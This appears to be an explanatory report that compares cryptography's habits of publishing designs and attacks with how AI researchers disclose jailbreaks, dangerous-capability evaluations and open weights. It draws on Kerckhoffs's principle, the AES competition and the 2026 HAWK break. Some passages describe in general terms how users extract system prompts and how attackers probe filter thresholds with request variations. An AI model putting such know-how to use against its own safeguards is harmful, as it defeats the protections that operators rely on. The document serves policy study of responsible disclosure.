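# Cryptography's publication culture as a model for publishing dangerous AI capability findings

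## How cryptographers and AI researchers each handle dangerous findings

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages secret, and how to prove who sent them, when an adversary may be listening. Unusually, academic cryptographers publish the full design of a system, invite other people to defeat it, and then publish the successful attacks under the attackers' names. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now also have to decide how much to publish when they find ways to trick a model into giving harmful help, or measure whether a model can assist with a weapon or a computer intrusion. Since about 2018, some have looked to security research for an answer.

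### Ciphers, keys and breaks

A cipher is a method for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right secret can unscramble it. In the oldest textbook example, the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. The number three is the key, the short secret that the system depends on, which the two sides can easily replace if it leaks. Cryptanalysis is the work of recovering the message without the key. *Introduction to Cryptanalysis* (Krzyzanowski, 2025) explains that criminals do it to steal and researchers do it to test ciphers. This cipher is easy to break because there are only 25 shifts to try. Trying every key in turn, which cryptographers call brute force, takes a few minutes with a pencil.

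Now suppose the sender swaps each letter for another according to a jumbled alphabet. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, too many to try by hand. But E is the most common letter in English, so the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for E, and a reader can work out the other letters from there. Cryptographers call this kind of shortcut a break, meaning an attack that defeats a cryptographic system with less work than its designers claimed.

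Academic cryptographers count any attack that takes less work than brute force as a break, even if it is impractical, as Schneier explains to students in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*. If brute force takes 2¹²⁸ encryptions, an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ is a break, although that is still too many to finish, even with about 260,000 times fewer encryptions. Cryptographers publish such results because they show that the cipher is weaker than advertised. They also publish attacks on deliberately weakened versions of a cipher, which repeat the scrambling step fewer times (use fewer "rounds"). According to Schneier, most breaks begin as attacks on these versions and are extended to the full cipher later, sometimes after years.

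Results from 2026 cover most of this range. In July the AI company Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One is on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It reaches 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and improves on earlier attacks by a factor of 200 to 800, but nobody can run it, because the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), judged it a small increment and thought the other attack far more important. That attack is on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, the technique by which a browser checks that a website is genuine. Against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had supplied as a target, the attack cut the expected number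 of steps to recover the key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and working code recovers it in a few hours. The full-size versions still can't be broken in practice, though they have about half the security their designers had claimed.

An attack that took an hour on a laptop completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in the US competition. In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two current US standards, and a panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack takes vastly more computation than the best older ones against the standards as they stand, and it also needs a large quantum computer. It matters because scaling up the standards would increase security much more slowly than people had believed.

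### Terms for AI

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. RAND, a research institute, has warned that anyone who steals them can misuse the model almost without restraint. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, and the developer can't change or withdraw them once someone has.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with something harmful, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets the model to help anyway.

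A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as assist with biological weapons or attack computer systems. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with a model than without it. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a model's help and 20 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is ten percentage points.

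### Two sets of habits

Schneier's course shows how openly cryptographers work. It consists almost entirely of published ciphers and published attacks on them, mostly from the proceedings of a few open conferences, and students are meant to break each cipher before reading how someone else did it. One of the ciphers is MacGuffin, which Schneier and Matt Blaze presented at a workshop. The workshop's proceedings, published in 1995, also contain an attack on it by Bart Preneel and Vincent Rijmen, who later co-designed AES. Another cipher, LOKI, was published in 1990. After others attacked it, its designers published a repaired version, and within a couple of years the Danish cryptographer Lars Knudsen had published results against that too. A successful attack is a normal way to build a reputation in the field, and designers often help. HAWK's team supplied the weakened target, and according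 to The Hacker News (2026) Anthropic thanked them for helping to verify the attack that damaged their scheme.

This openness took time to establish. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) report in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that papers whose main result is an attack were once controversial but are now common at security conferences. The openness also doesn't extend to all cryptographers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, even list cryptography among the more secretive sciences, alongside biosecurity and nuclear security. That description fits government agencies better than universities, whose culture is the one AI researchers might copy. Green mentions, for example, that the US National Security Agency has done substantial non-public testing of AES.

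Even in cryptography, researchers don't always publish an attack immediately. Under full disclosure, the finder releases every detail of a weakness with no private notice first. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells those who can fix the weakness and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published at the end of July.

AI researchers have no such settled routine. Academic machine learning researchers have traditionally shared their papers, code and often trained models freely. But companies now build the most capable models, and Hall and colleagues note that these companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train. Researchers inside and outside the companies publish jailbreaks, sometimes with the working prompts. Developers also publish reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, but they commonly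 remove the test questions and the details that would most help someone planning harm. Other results stay internal, and outsiders don't know how many.

Researchers may hold findings back for reasons other than danger. Alongside the HAWK and AES papers, Anthropic gave headline figures for attacks on weakened versions of the ciphers LEA and Serpent, but kept the details for later because its researchers had not finished checking them. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month of checking to become confident in it. Hints of unpublished findings can also get out. Before Anthropic's lattice results came out in November, vague social media posts by laboratory employees and alarmed talk among cryptographers were already circulating, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*.

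### How the comparison entered AI

Two episodes brought computer security's ideas about disclosure into AI. The first was the publication in February 2018 of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a long survey of how people might misuse AI, written by 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies. One of its four main recommendations was to find best practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, "such as computer security", and import them where they fit. The survey put most of the specifics as questions: whether there should be a confidential channel for reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems, as there is for software, whether researchers might delay or withhold some findings, and whether some work should go through a risk assessment first. It also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse when the real motive is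 commercial.

Their model was computer security, where a researcher typically finds a mistake in a product that its maker can repair. Cryptanalysts often find a weakness in the mathematics of a design instead, and the remedy may be to abandon the design.

A year later, OpenAI tested the idea publicly with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) that wrote unusually coherent text by predicting one word after another. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the trained model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released a much smaller model and a technical paper, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. In May it began what it called staged release, publishing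 larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, when it reported having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The debate that followed was almost entirely in terms of security. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out at the time that the 2018 report's lead author had joined OpenAI and was heavily involved in the decision. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) compared a sudden full release to a zero-day, an attack that defenders have had no chance to prepare for. He guessed that another organisation could reproduce the model in a couple of months for about $100,000. He therefore thought the delay would give society some time to prepare, but it would also keep the model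 from small organisations and do little to stop a foreign government, and he ended up undecided.

EFF, a digital-rights group whose own Peter Eckersley had co-written the 2018 report, thought the analogy useless. It argued that responsible disclosure needs a vendor who can fix the problem and a point at which the facts become public, and that OpenAI had offered neither. OpenAI resolved the complaint about timing when it released the weights and code in November, but there was still no vendor who could fix the problem, because no company can stop readers from believing fake news.

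Others drew on computer security to argue for release. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that both wrote and detected fake news articles. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers argued that defenders needed the weights to do proper threat modelling, the practice of studying the attacks an adversary might use. He also argued that because the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, a serious adversary would build a bigger one anyway. His team still vetted the researchers who applied for the largest version. Two master's students at Brown University went further and released their own copy of GPT-2, and one of them objected that software embargoes often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed several of these people, concluded that AI researchers had borrowed security's conclusions along with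 its vocabulary, and proposed a framework for judging when publication helps defenders more than attackers.

The GPT-2 case did not settle which side was right. The model may have been too weak to do much damage however OpenAI released it, and the company admitted that it could not see every misuse. Secrecy could only have worked temporarily. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. AI companies have still continued to restrict access to some models. In April 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to vetted users, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026).

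Cryptography itself entered the discussion a little later, in 2020, when Abhishek Gupta and colleagues wrote in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* that cryptographers share their systems openly so that as many people as possible can look for faults, and that AI needed the same. Hall and colleagues made the fuller case in 2025, starting from Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

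### Design, attack and measurement

Much of the confusion over GPT-2 came from treating separate decisions as one. OpenAI withheld a design, in the broad sense that includes the trained model, and defended this with a term meant for reporting attacks. But it published samples and test scores, which measure what the model could do. Howard thought this was the most consequential step, because showing that something is possible is often the hard part.

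| What a researcher might publish | In cryptography | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| A design | The full specification of a cipher or signature scheme | Architecture, training method, data, weights |
| An attack | A way to recover a key or forge a signature | A jailbreak, or another way around a safeguard |
| A measurement | The estimated cost of the best known attack | Results of dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift studies |

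The answers can differ even within a single case. HAWK's designers published their full specification because the US competition depends on outsiders looking for flaws. The attack came out with demonstration code after an embargo, and it put no one's data at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK. The measurement had come eight days before the attack, when researchers from Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. The Hacker News reported that five AI models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 of the full-strength ones. There is no one to notify privately about such results, and no patch for them. They can prompt designers to recheck old ciphers and attackers to try the same models.

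One publication can also belong in two rows. The HAWK paper presents an attack on a signature scheme, but the account that came with it is a measurement of Mythos, since it reports that the attack took about 60 hours of work, roughly $100,000, and one human operator who was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. The two fields also differ greatly within the top row. A published cipher shows an adversary how the cipher works, while published weights give him a working tool that he can use the same day and strip of its safeguards.

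Anthropic described the HAWK attack as cryptographic research working as intended, but left open what researchers should do when a model finds a flaw in a system that people already rely on. It is also unclear which findings about AI models themselves benefit from the openness that cryptographers practise, which do harm once they are public, and what options researchers have between full publication and silence.

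## What Kerckhoffs's principle says and what it leaves open

Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher that many officers could use over a long period in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article in the January 1883 issue of a French military journal. Kerckhoffs's principle is the second requirement, that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble ("Il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret, et qu'il puisse sans inconvénient tomber entre ...").

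Kerckhoffs explained that his objection to secrecy applied to the physical parts of a system, such as its tables, codebooks or machines, and not to the key. He wanted the French army to stop using its codebook, a dictionary for turning words and phrases into numbers, because an army that hands out many copies is likely to lose one. His third requirement was that the correspondents be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a reprint, that people often forget the part about changing the key.

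In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the rule a mathematical assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key. The sender scrambles the message with the transformation for the chosen key, and a receiver who knows the key can undo it. In a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, the key is the number of places. The enemy knows the whole family and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers have to expect that someone will eventually discover how their system works.

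### Why the secret should be the key

The argument for the principle starts from the ways an enemy can learn a design. Soldiers lose equipment, and Kerckhoffs pointed out that if many people hold a system that needs secrecy, any battle one of them fights in could compromise it, even if none of them is a traitor. People also steal or sell secrets. Kerckhoffs recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. An opponent who can buy a product can also take it apart. In *Decrypting the secret to strong security*, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2003) doubted that software companies could stop serious opponents from reverse-engineering their code. He added that the combatants in the Second World War had hidden their cipher systems from the public much more successfully than from each other.

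An army can recover from a leaked key by picking a new one, but if its design leaks, it has to invent another, test it and deliver it to every user, and its messages are exposed until it has finished. Diffie's general rule was that people should treat any secret they can't readily change as a vulnerability. Since the design will probably leak and is hard to replace, while the key is easy to replace, the designer should make security depend on the key alone.

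Kerckhoffs was less confident about that last step than cryptographers are now. He called the freedom to change keys essential but deceptive, because nobody should count on being able to change them during a long campaign. Until the key changed, an enemy who had worked it out could read every new message immediately. Computers have largely removed this difficulty, and a browser and a website now agree on a new key for each connection without the user noticing.

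They have also made it easy to use keys that nobody can guess. A modern key is often a string of 128 zeros and ones, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities. An attacker who knows the whole design but has found no weakness in it would need more than five billion years on average to find the key, even with a billion machines that each try a trillion keys a second. If the key leaks, its owner can generate another in a fraction of a second, and the attacker has to start again. The new key protects only later messages, though, and anyone who has the old one can still read messages he recorded earlier.

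Hiding the design as well adds little to this. Shannon noted that a codebreaker who doesn't know which of three ciphers the sender used can treat the choice as part of the key. The uncertainty at most triples his work, the same as adding about 1.6 bits to the key. A novel design would make more work for him, but nobody knows how much more. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point in a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. Felten wrote that the owner of a random key can calculate the odds that an enemy will guess it, but not the odds that he will guess the algorithm.

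### Publication is a separate decision

Kerckhoffs's second requirement is a rule for designers. An army could keep its cipher secret and still comply, provided that a leak would do no harm. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, Schneier (2002) argues that whether a system would survive publication is a separate question from whether to publish it. Publication helps in cryptography because a large community can evaluate the systems, and because other people on the same side need to build similar ones and can learn from the mistakes. Schneier thinks a government should keep its missile guidance algorithms classified even if the missiles would work just as well after publication, because few friends and several enemies could use them.

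The principle therefore doesn't oblige anyone to publish attacks either. Kerckhoffs did publish them, in an article that shows readers how to break ciphers that respected authorities were recommending, and he wrote that he did not think this made him a bad citizen. Gantmann and Akhawe call the article a prototype of the modern attack paper. But his reasons for publishing attacks were separate from the principle. He blamed the army's misplaced confidence partly on the lack of serious writing about codebreaking, and he believed that officers who had never learned to break a cipher would make blunders that gave away the key.

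Later writers have tended to conflate Kerckhoffs's principle with the case for discussing weaknesses openly. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, quoted Kerckhoffs's sentence to support their argument that discouraging or outlawing discussion of weaknesses is dangerous. They may well be right, but the sentence doesn't establish it. An AI researcher can fully accept the principle and still decide not to publish a working jailbreak, but can't count its secrecy as a safeguard, because someone else may find the jailbreak.

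### Obscurity as the only defence and as one layer

The principle also leaves room for some secrecy. Hall and colleagues concede that attackers have more to do if a company builds in the best protections it can and also keeps quiet about how they work. They object to security by obscurity in the strict sense, which means relying on an attacker's ignorance as the main defence. The CERIAS post, whose author had helped to popularise the slogan against obscurity in the early 1990s, is more favourable to secrecy. It argues that secrecy slows attackers down and forces them to probe, which may give them away. But it agrees that no one should depend on secrecy as the primary protection or expect to hide a known flaw indefinitely.

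Hall and colleagues nevertheless think that obscurity tends to make designs worse. Owners who feel protected by it become overconfident. They also miss faults that outsiders would have reported and that attackers can still find. When designers state their assumptions openly, other people can test them and discover sooner which are false. Their example is SIKE, which relied on a published method called SIDH. The researchers who broke SIDH noted in the same paper that their attack extended to SIKE.

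Until recently, the support for this view was mostly professional experience. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) provides a mathematical model. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper by Hall and colleagues. In the model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, while bad hackers exploit or sell it and usually gain more. Examining an open system is free, but examining a closed one has a cost. If several hackers choose the same system, the more skilled have a better chance of finding the flaw first, and each additional hacker lowers the others' chances.

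Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 2 to a researcher, and examining a closed system costs 3. The researcher won't examine it, but the criminal might. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to win a closed system than an open one in any equilibrium (a state in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently). They argue that the number needed is realistic. If a system attracts five hackers on average, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

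The proof requires at least a few good hackers who can examine open systems at no cost, and Park and Park say that it doesn't carry over directly if everyone faces a small cost. It also counts a good hacker's win as a gain for security because the owner can then repair the flaw. That assumption is reasonable for most software, but much less certain for AI models. Hall and colleagues themselves mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because weaknesses in both AI and biosecurity are hard to fix once someone has found them.

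Recent advice on AI mostly treats secrecy as one layer of defense. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from computer security that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, but it also recommends care with the details of specific vulnerabilities and advance notice to those who can fix them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for standard documents describing AI systems, would make the design and evaluation methods public but restrict filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing safeguards to trusted channels. Both positions are compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the safeguards would still work reasonably well if the restricted details leaked.

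### What could serve as the key in an AI system

Machine-learning researchers adopted Kerckhoffs's principle while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, such as a photograph with slightly changed pixels that a classifier mislabels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) allows a defender to keep a small secret, which should generally be easy to replace after a leak and should not reveal any information about itself to an attacker who can query the system. A defence that adds the same random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the actual one to recover the numbers. Drawing new random numbers for each output avoids this problem.

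A well-made cipher key meets both conditions, but a model's weights don't meet the first. Changing a stolen key shuts the thief out of all later messages. If weights are stolen, the developer can train another model at great expense, but the thief's copy will work as well as before. Diffie would call such secrets vulnerabilities, though he accepted that people sometimes need them. A developer who has one can only guard it closely.

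System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation, are the opposite case. Developers can rewrite them in minutes, but users have often gotten models to reproduce them. A replacement written for the same purpose will also be much like the original. It is safest to write a system prompt on the assumption that users will read it.

Filters are harder to judge. A filter is typically a separate model that scores requests or answers and blocks those above a threshold. The operator can change the threshold at once and retrain the filter with more effort. But thresholds are not interchangeable in the way that Shannon showed keys essentially are in a large class of ciphers, because a low threshold blocks too many harmless requests and a high one lets too many harmful requests through. That leaves a narrow usable range, which an attacker can explore by sending variations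 of a request and seeing which get past. Similarly, some defences for image classifiers hid the gradients, which an attacker can use to work out how to change a picture, and attackers recovered them by querying the system. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) therefore judged the security gains from a secret design to be quite limited.

They may still be worth having, since probing takes time and an operator can watch for it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that descriptions of how a developer trains a model to behave seldom expose specific weaknesses, while details of classifiers and monitoring could. It suggests giving those details to trusted third parties, but everyone else must then take the filter's strength on trust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers differ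 widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards, and there is little evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses. The paper on internal deployments acknowledges that some developers may also be keeping quiet because their safeguards are weak.

The questions in a dangerous-capability evaluation are closer to a key. An evaluator can publish the method, keep the questions secret and write new ones after a leak, although this takes experts' time and the leak may go unnoticed. A related problem is that people game a measure once they know that important decisions depend on it, so publishing the measure makes it less useful. Hall and colleagues see no good counterpart to this problem in security. Some questions about weapons also contain dangerous details, and replacing the questions after a leak doesn't make those details secret again.

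Knowledge of a harmful procedure can't be replaced the way a key can. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the explanation is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. No one can change the biology that makes the procedure work. A government might develop a vaccine, but that would take far longer than changing a key. Kerckhoffs's argument gives little reason to publish such a procedure, because it depends on relying on a secret that is easy to replace instead of one that is hard to replace, and no easily replaced secret exists in this case. Schneier describes a similar difficulty in airline security, which depends on dozens of separate secrets, from cockpit door design to bomb detector settings. Nobody can compress them into a single key, so the system is inherently fragile, and the best its operators can do is keep the number of secrets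 small.

### Open weights

Open weights are the hardest case because the developer has nothing left to replace. Whoever has a copy can run it without the developer's filters and ignore any later fix. Hall and colleagues describe a precedent in privacy research. Companies and public bodies published "anonymised" records, including Netflix viewing histories and census data, and researchers then showed how to identify the people in them. Organisations became more careful afterwards, but nobody could take back the data already published.

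Applied literally, Kerckhoffs's second requirement means that a developer should release weights only if the model would do no serious harm in hostile hands, even with its safeguards removed. A model with no useful information about weapons passes this test for weapons. For a more capable model, the protection has to come from limits on what it can do. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report* lists among ways to make systems more resistant to misuse.

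*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that openness also helps defenders, because users can retrain an open model to behave better and add their own guardrails. This is useful to a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to remove the guardrails. The paper concludes that there is no simple rule, and that the right degree of openness depends on the developer, the users, the purpose and the regulations in force.

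Keeping the weights closed doesn't satisfy Kerckhoffs's requirement either. If a model would be disastrous if stolen, its safety depends on a large secret that the developer can't change. Kerckhoffs's reasoning supports building models that would be less dangerous if stolen. Nobody yet knows how to do that for the most capable models, so his reasoning also gives their developers a reason to spend heavily on preventing theft.

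### Safeguards that have no key

A more basic objection to applying the principle to AI is that a safeguard may have no key. In Shannon's theory, the receiver differs from the eavesdropper only in knowing which key the sender chose. He wrote that a cipher with one possible key gives no secrecy, because both then have the same information. A public chatbot is much like such a cipher. Honest users and attackers type into the same box, and the safeguard has to distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner mainly by what they write. The attacker doesn't need to discover a secret, only a wording that works. Nothing corresponds to the 2¹²⁸ guesses, so a designer who assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key has nothing left to rely on. Some obscurity may then be the best protection available.

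Researchers have tried to answer this by building keys into models. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed transforming each input with a secret key before classifying it, and assumed that attackers knew every other detail. In *The Taboo Trap* (2018), the key selects which internal signals the defender checks for signs of tampering, and the defender can change the key after an attack. *Sitatapatra* (2019) put keys inside image classifiers so that an altered picture that fools one classifier fails against another with a different key. A camera maker could then give each bank its own key, but could not do the same for each buyer of a cheap camera.

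These keys fall well short of a cipher's. The method in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) requires the defender to retrain the model to change the key. *Sitatapatra* concedes that an opponent who can observe a protected system's inputs and outputs can still construct attacks on it. Everyone who uses a public chatbot has roughly that access. Giving each company's chatbot a different key might stop one jailbreak from working on all of them, but it wouldn't protect any single chatbot from a patient user.

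A more promising key is a login, which lies outside the model and can be given to the toxicologist but not the poisoner. Developers issue such logins when they restrict a capability to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Each login is secret, and the developer can cancel it and issue another. This protection lasts only while the developer runs the model, and it is only as good as the vetting.

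Kerckhoffs's principle can still be a useful assumption for safeguards open to everyone, even where no key exists. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to evaluate a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it, because a defence that survives this will also survive someone who knows less. If it fails, its designers learn that they were depending on the attacker's ignorance, and can decide whether that is acceptable given the potential harm. They can't calculate the safeguard's strength as they could with a random key. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender would have to show that no attack works. The defender can gain confidence only as determined attempts to break the defence fail.

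## How public attack earns trust in a design

Ciphers mostly earn trust by surviving public attack, because hardly any come with a proof that no attack exists. The best-known exception is the one-time pad, whose key is random, as long as the message and never used twice. Shannon proved that an eavesdropper learns nothing from a message encrypted this way, however much computing power he has. But few people use it, because exchanging a gigabyte of messages requires first sharing a gigabyte of key. For ciphers with short keys, a proof that no efficient attack exists would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve.

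Designers often prove only that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve some mathematical problem that looks hard. Attackers then know where to look, but somebody still has to test whether the problem is hard. Designers also choose key sizes from experience. Straznickas and Weis note in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the paper on Anthropic's HAWK attack, that HAWK's designers set its security levels based on the best attacks known at the time.

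According to Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), cryptographers wait to trust a system until enough people have spent enough time trying to break it. This is reasonable because a flaw is less likely to stay hidden the longer people look for it. Suppose a competent team has a one-in-ten chance of finding a design's flaw in a year. The chance that the flaw stays hidden is about 35% after ten team-years and about 1.5% after forty. If nobody looks, the passage of time is no evidence that the design is secure. Hall and colleagues cite a similar warning from Schneier that open-source code is more secure only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

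The arithmetic holds only if teams fail independently, and they usually don't, because they read the same papers and try the same methods. A new method can therefore break a design that has survived decades of attacks.

### The AES competition

NIST, the US standards agency, organised this kind of scrutiny when it replaced DES, the American encryption standard since 1977. DES had a 56-bit key, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a key in 56 hours. Many cryptographers also distrusted DES because the government had kept the reasoning behind its design secret.

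In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted a successor and asked for comments on the requirements. It issued the formal call in September. Entrants had to submit a cipher that encrypted 128 bits at a time and accepted keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. They also had to publish the full specification, explain how the cipher resisted known attacks, and let anyone use it without paying royalties if it won. NIST received 21 entries and accepted 15 as complete.

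The designers presented their ciphers at a conference in August 1998, and other cryptographers found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during the conference. Over the following year, cryptographers published attacks on several more entries. Rival teams did much of this work, since each had the skill to break the others' ciphers and a good reason to try. In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. It then invited more attacks and speed comparisons, and held another conference, where the finalists' designers defended their work.

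No one broke any of the five finalists. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. NIST thought Serpent had a larger safety margin, but Rijndael was fast on everything from smart cards to servers. Public attack had eliminated the weak designs, so NIST could choose among the remaining ones on practical grounds.

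Researchers kept attacking AES after it was chosen. In 2000 the best attacks reached seven of the ten rounds that AES uses with a 128-bit key. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found an attack on all ten, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key. That is a break by the strict definition, though it makes no practical difference. Anthropic's attack of July 2026 still reaches only seven rounds. This record is strong evidence of AES's security, because researchers have attacked the same design for a quarter of a century and made very little progress.

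### Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

NIST used the same method to find schemes that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and accepted 69 candidates in 2017. Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens of IBM published an attack in February 2022. For Rainbow's smallest second-round parameters, his program recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop, and NIST did not choose the scheme.

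That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE, a key-agreement scheme that NIST had just moved into a fourth round. The attack took about an hour on a single traditional PC, according to SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour*. Quanta Magazine reported that another expert soon cut this to ten minutes for the low-security version and a couple of hours for the high-security one. The method underlying SIKE had been public since 2011, and the attack relied on a theorem from 1997, but nobody had made the connection before.

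Neither attack discredited every scheme related to its target. A contributor to NIST's forum argued in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* that both attacks exploited specific weaknesses rather than flaws shared by whole families of schemes. Relatives of both targets are still candidates in NIST's later contest for additional signatures, which HAWK also entered. PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025) reports that NIST received 50 submissions, accepted 40 as candidates in 2023 and had 14 left in October 2024. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (May 2026) lists HAWK among the nine.

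HAWK depends on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a set of short arrows that generates the grid, and the public key gives the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. To forge signatures, an attacker must find arrows that fit those measurements. The best previously known method repeatedly searched for the shortest arrow in smaller grids, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of those grids. Straznickas and Weis used a symmetry in HAWK's number system to build a second grid, with half as many dimensions, from the public key alone. An attacker can use the shortest arrows in this second grid to compute a key that signs as well as the original.

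For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two full-size versions, the hardest step of the attack used to require grids of dimension 452 and now requires 257. The estimated number of elementary operations needed to find a key drops from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, well below the roughly 2¹⁴³ required for NIST's lowest security category. For HAWK-1024, it drops from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². The Hacker News reports that the attack on HAWK-256, the weakened version, is expected to take three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

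The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Doubling the parameters would have repaired the scheme but made it uncompetitive, and NIST had said that any new lattice signature must clearly outperform the ones it already had. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the team had knowingly taken a risk for efficiency and had gone "one step too far".

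HAWK had survived two years of review, but not comfortably. In 2024 researchers broke the mathematical assumption its designers had first relied on, and the designers amended it. A year later van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that anyone who knew one more symmetry of the right kind could halve the scheme's bits of security. Pulles is one of HAWK's designers. When NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, it said that a main challenge was to better understand the "relatively novel security assumptions" (quoted by John Preuß Mattsson in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). Ducas counted three or four earlier attacks that had come very close to succeeding.

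Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted another attack, weaker and based on different mathematics, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. For HAWK-512, it needs grids of dimension 385. So the number of years a scheme has survived is a poor measure of its safety. It is more informative to ask how close the failed attacks came and whether the designers had to change their claims.

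Trust in a design also depends on who has attacked it. A model and one researcher who was not a lattice specialist found the HAWK attack. A scheme that survived ten years because few specialists had time to examine it may not survive once anyone can pay for a model's help. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve. AES has so far withstood attacks made with the help of models.

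### Secret designs that failed in use

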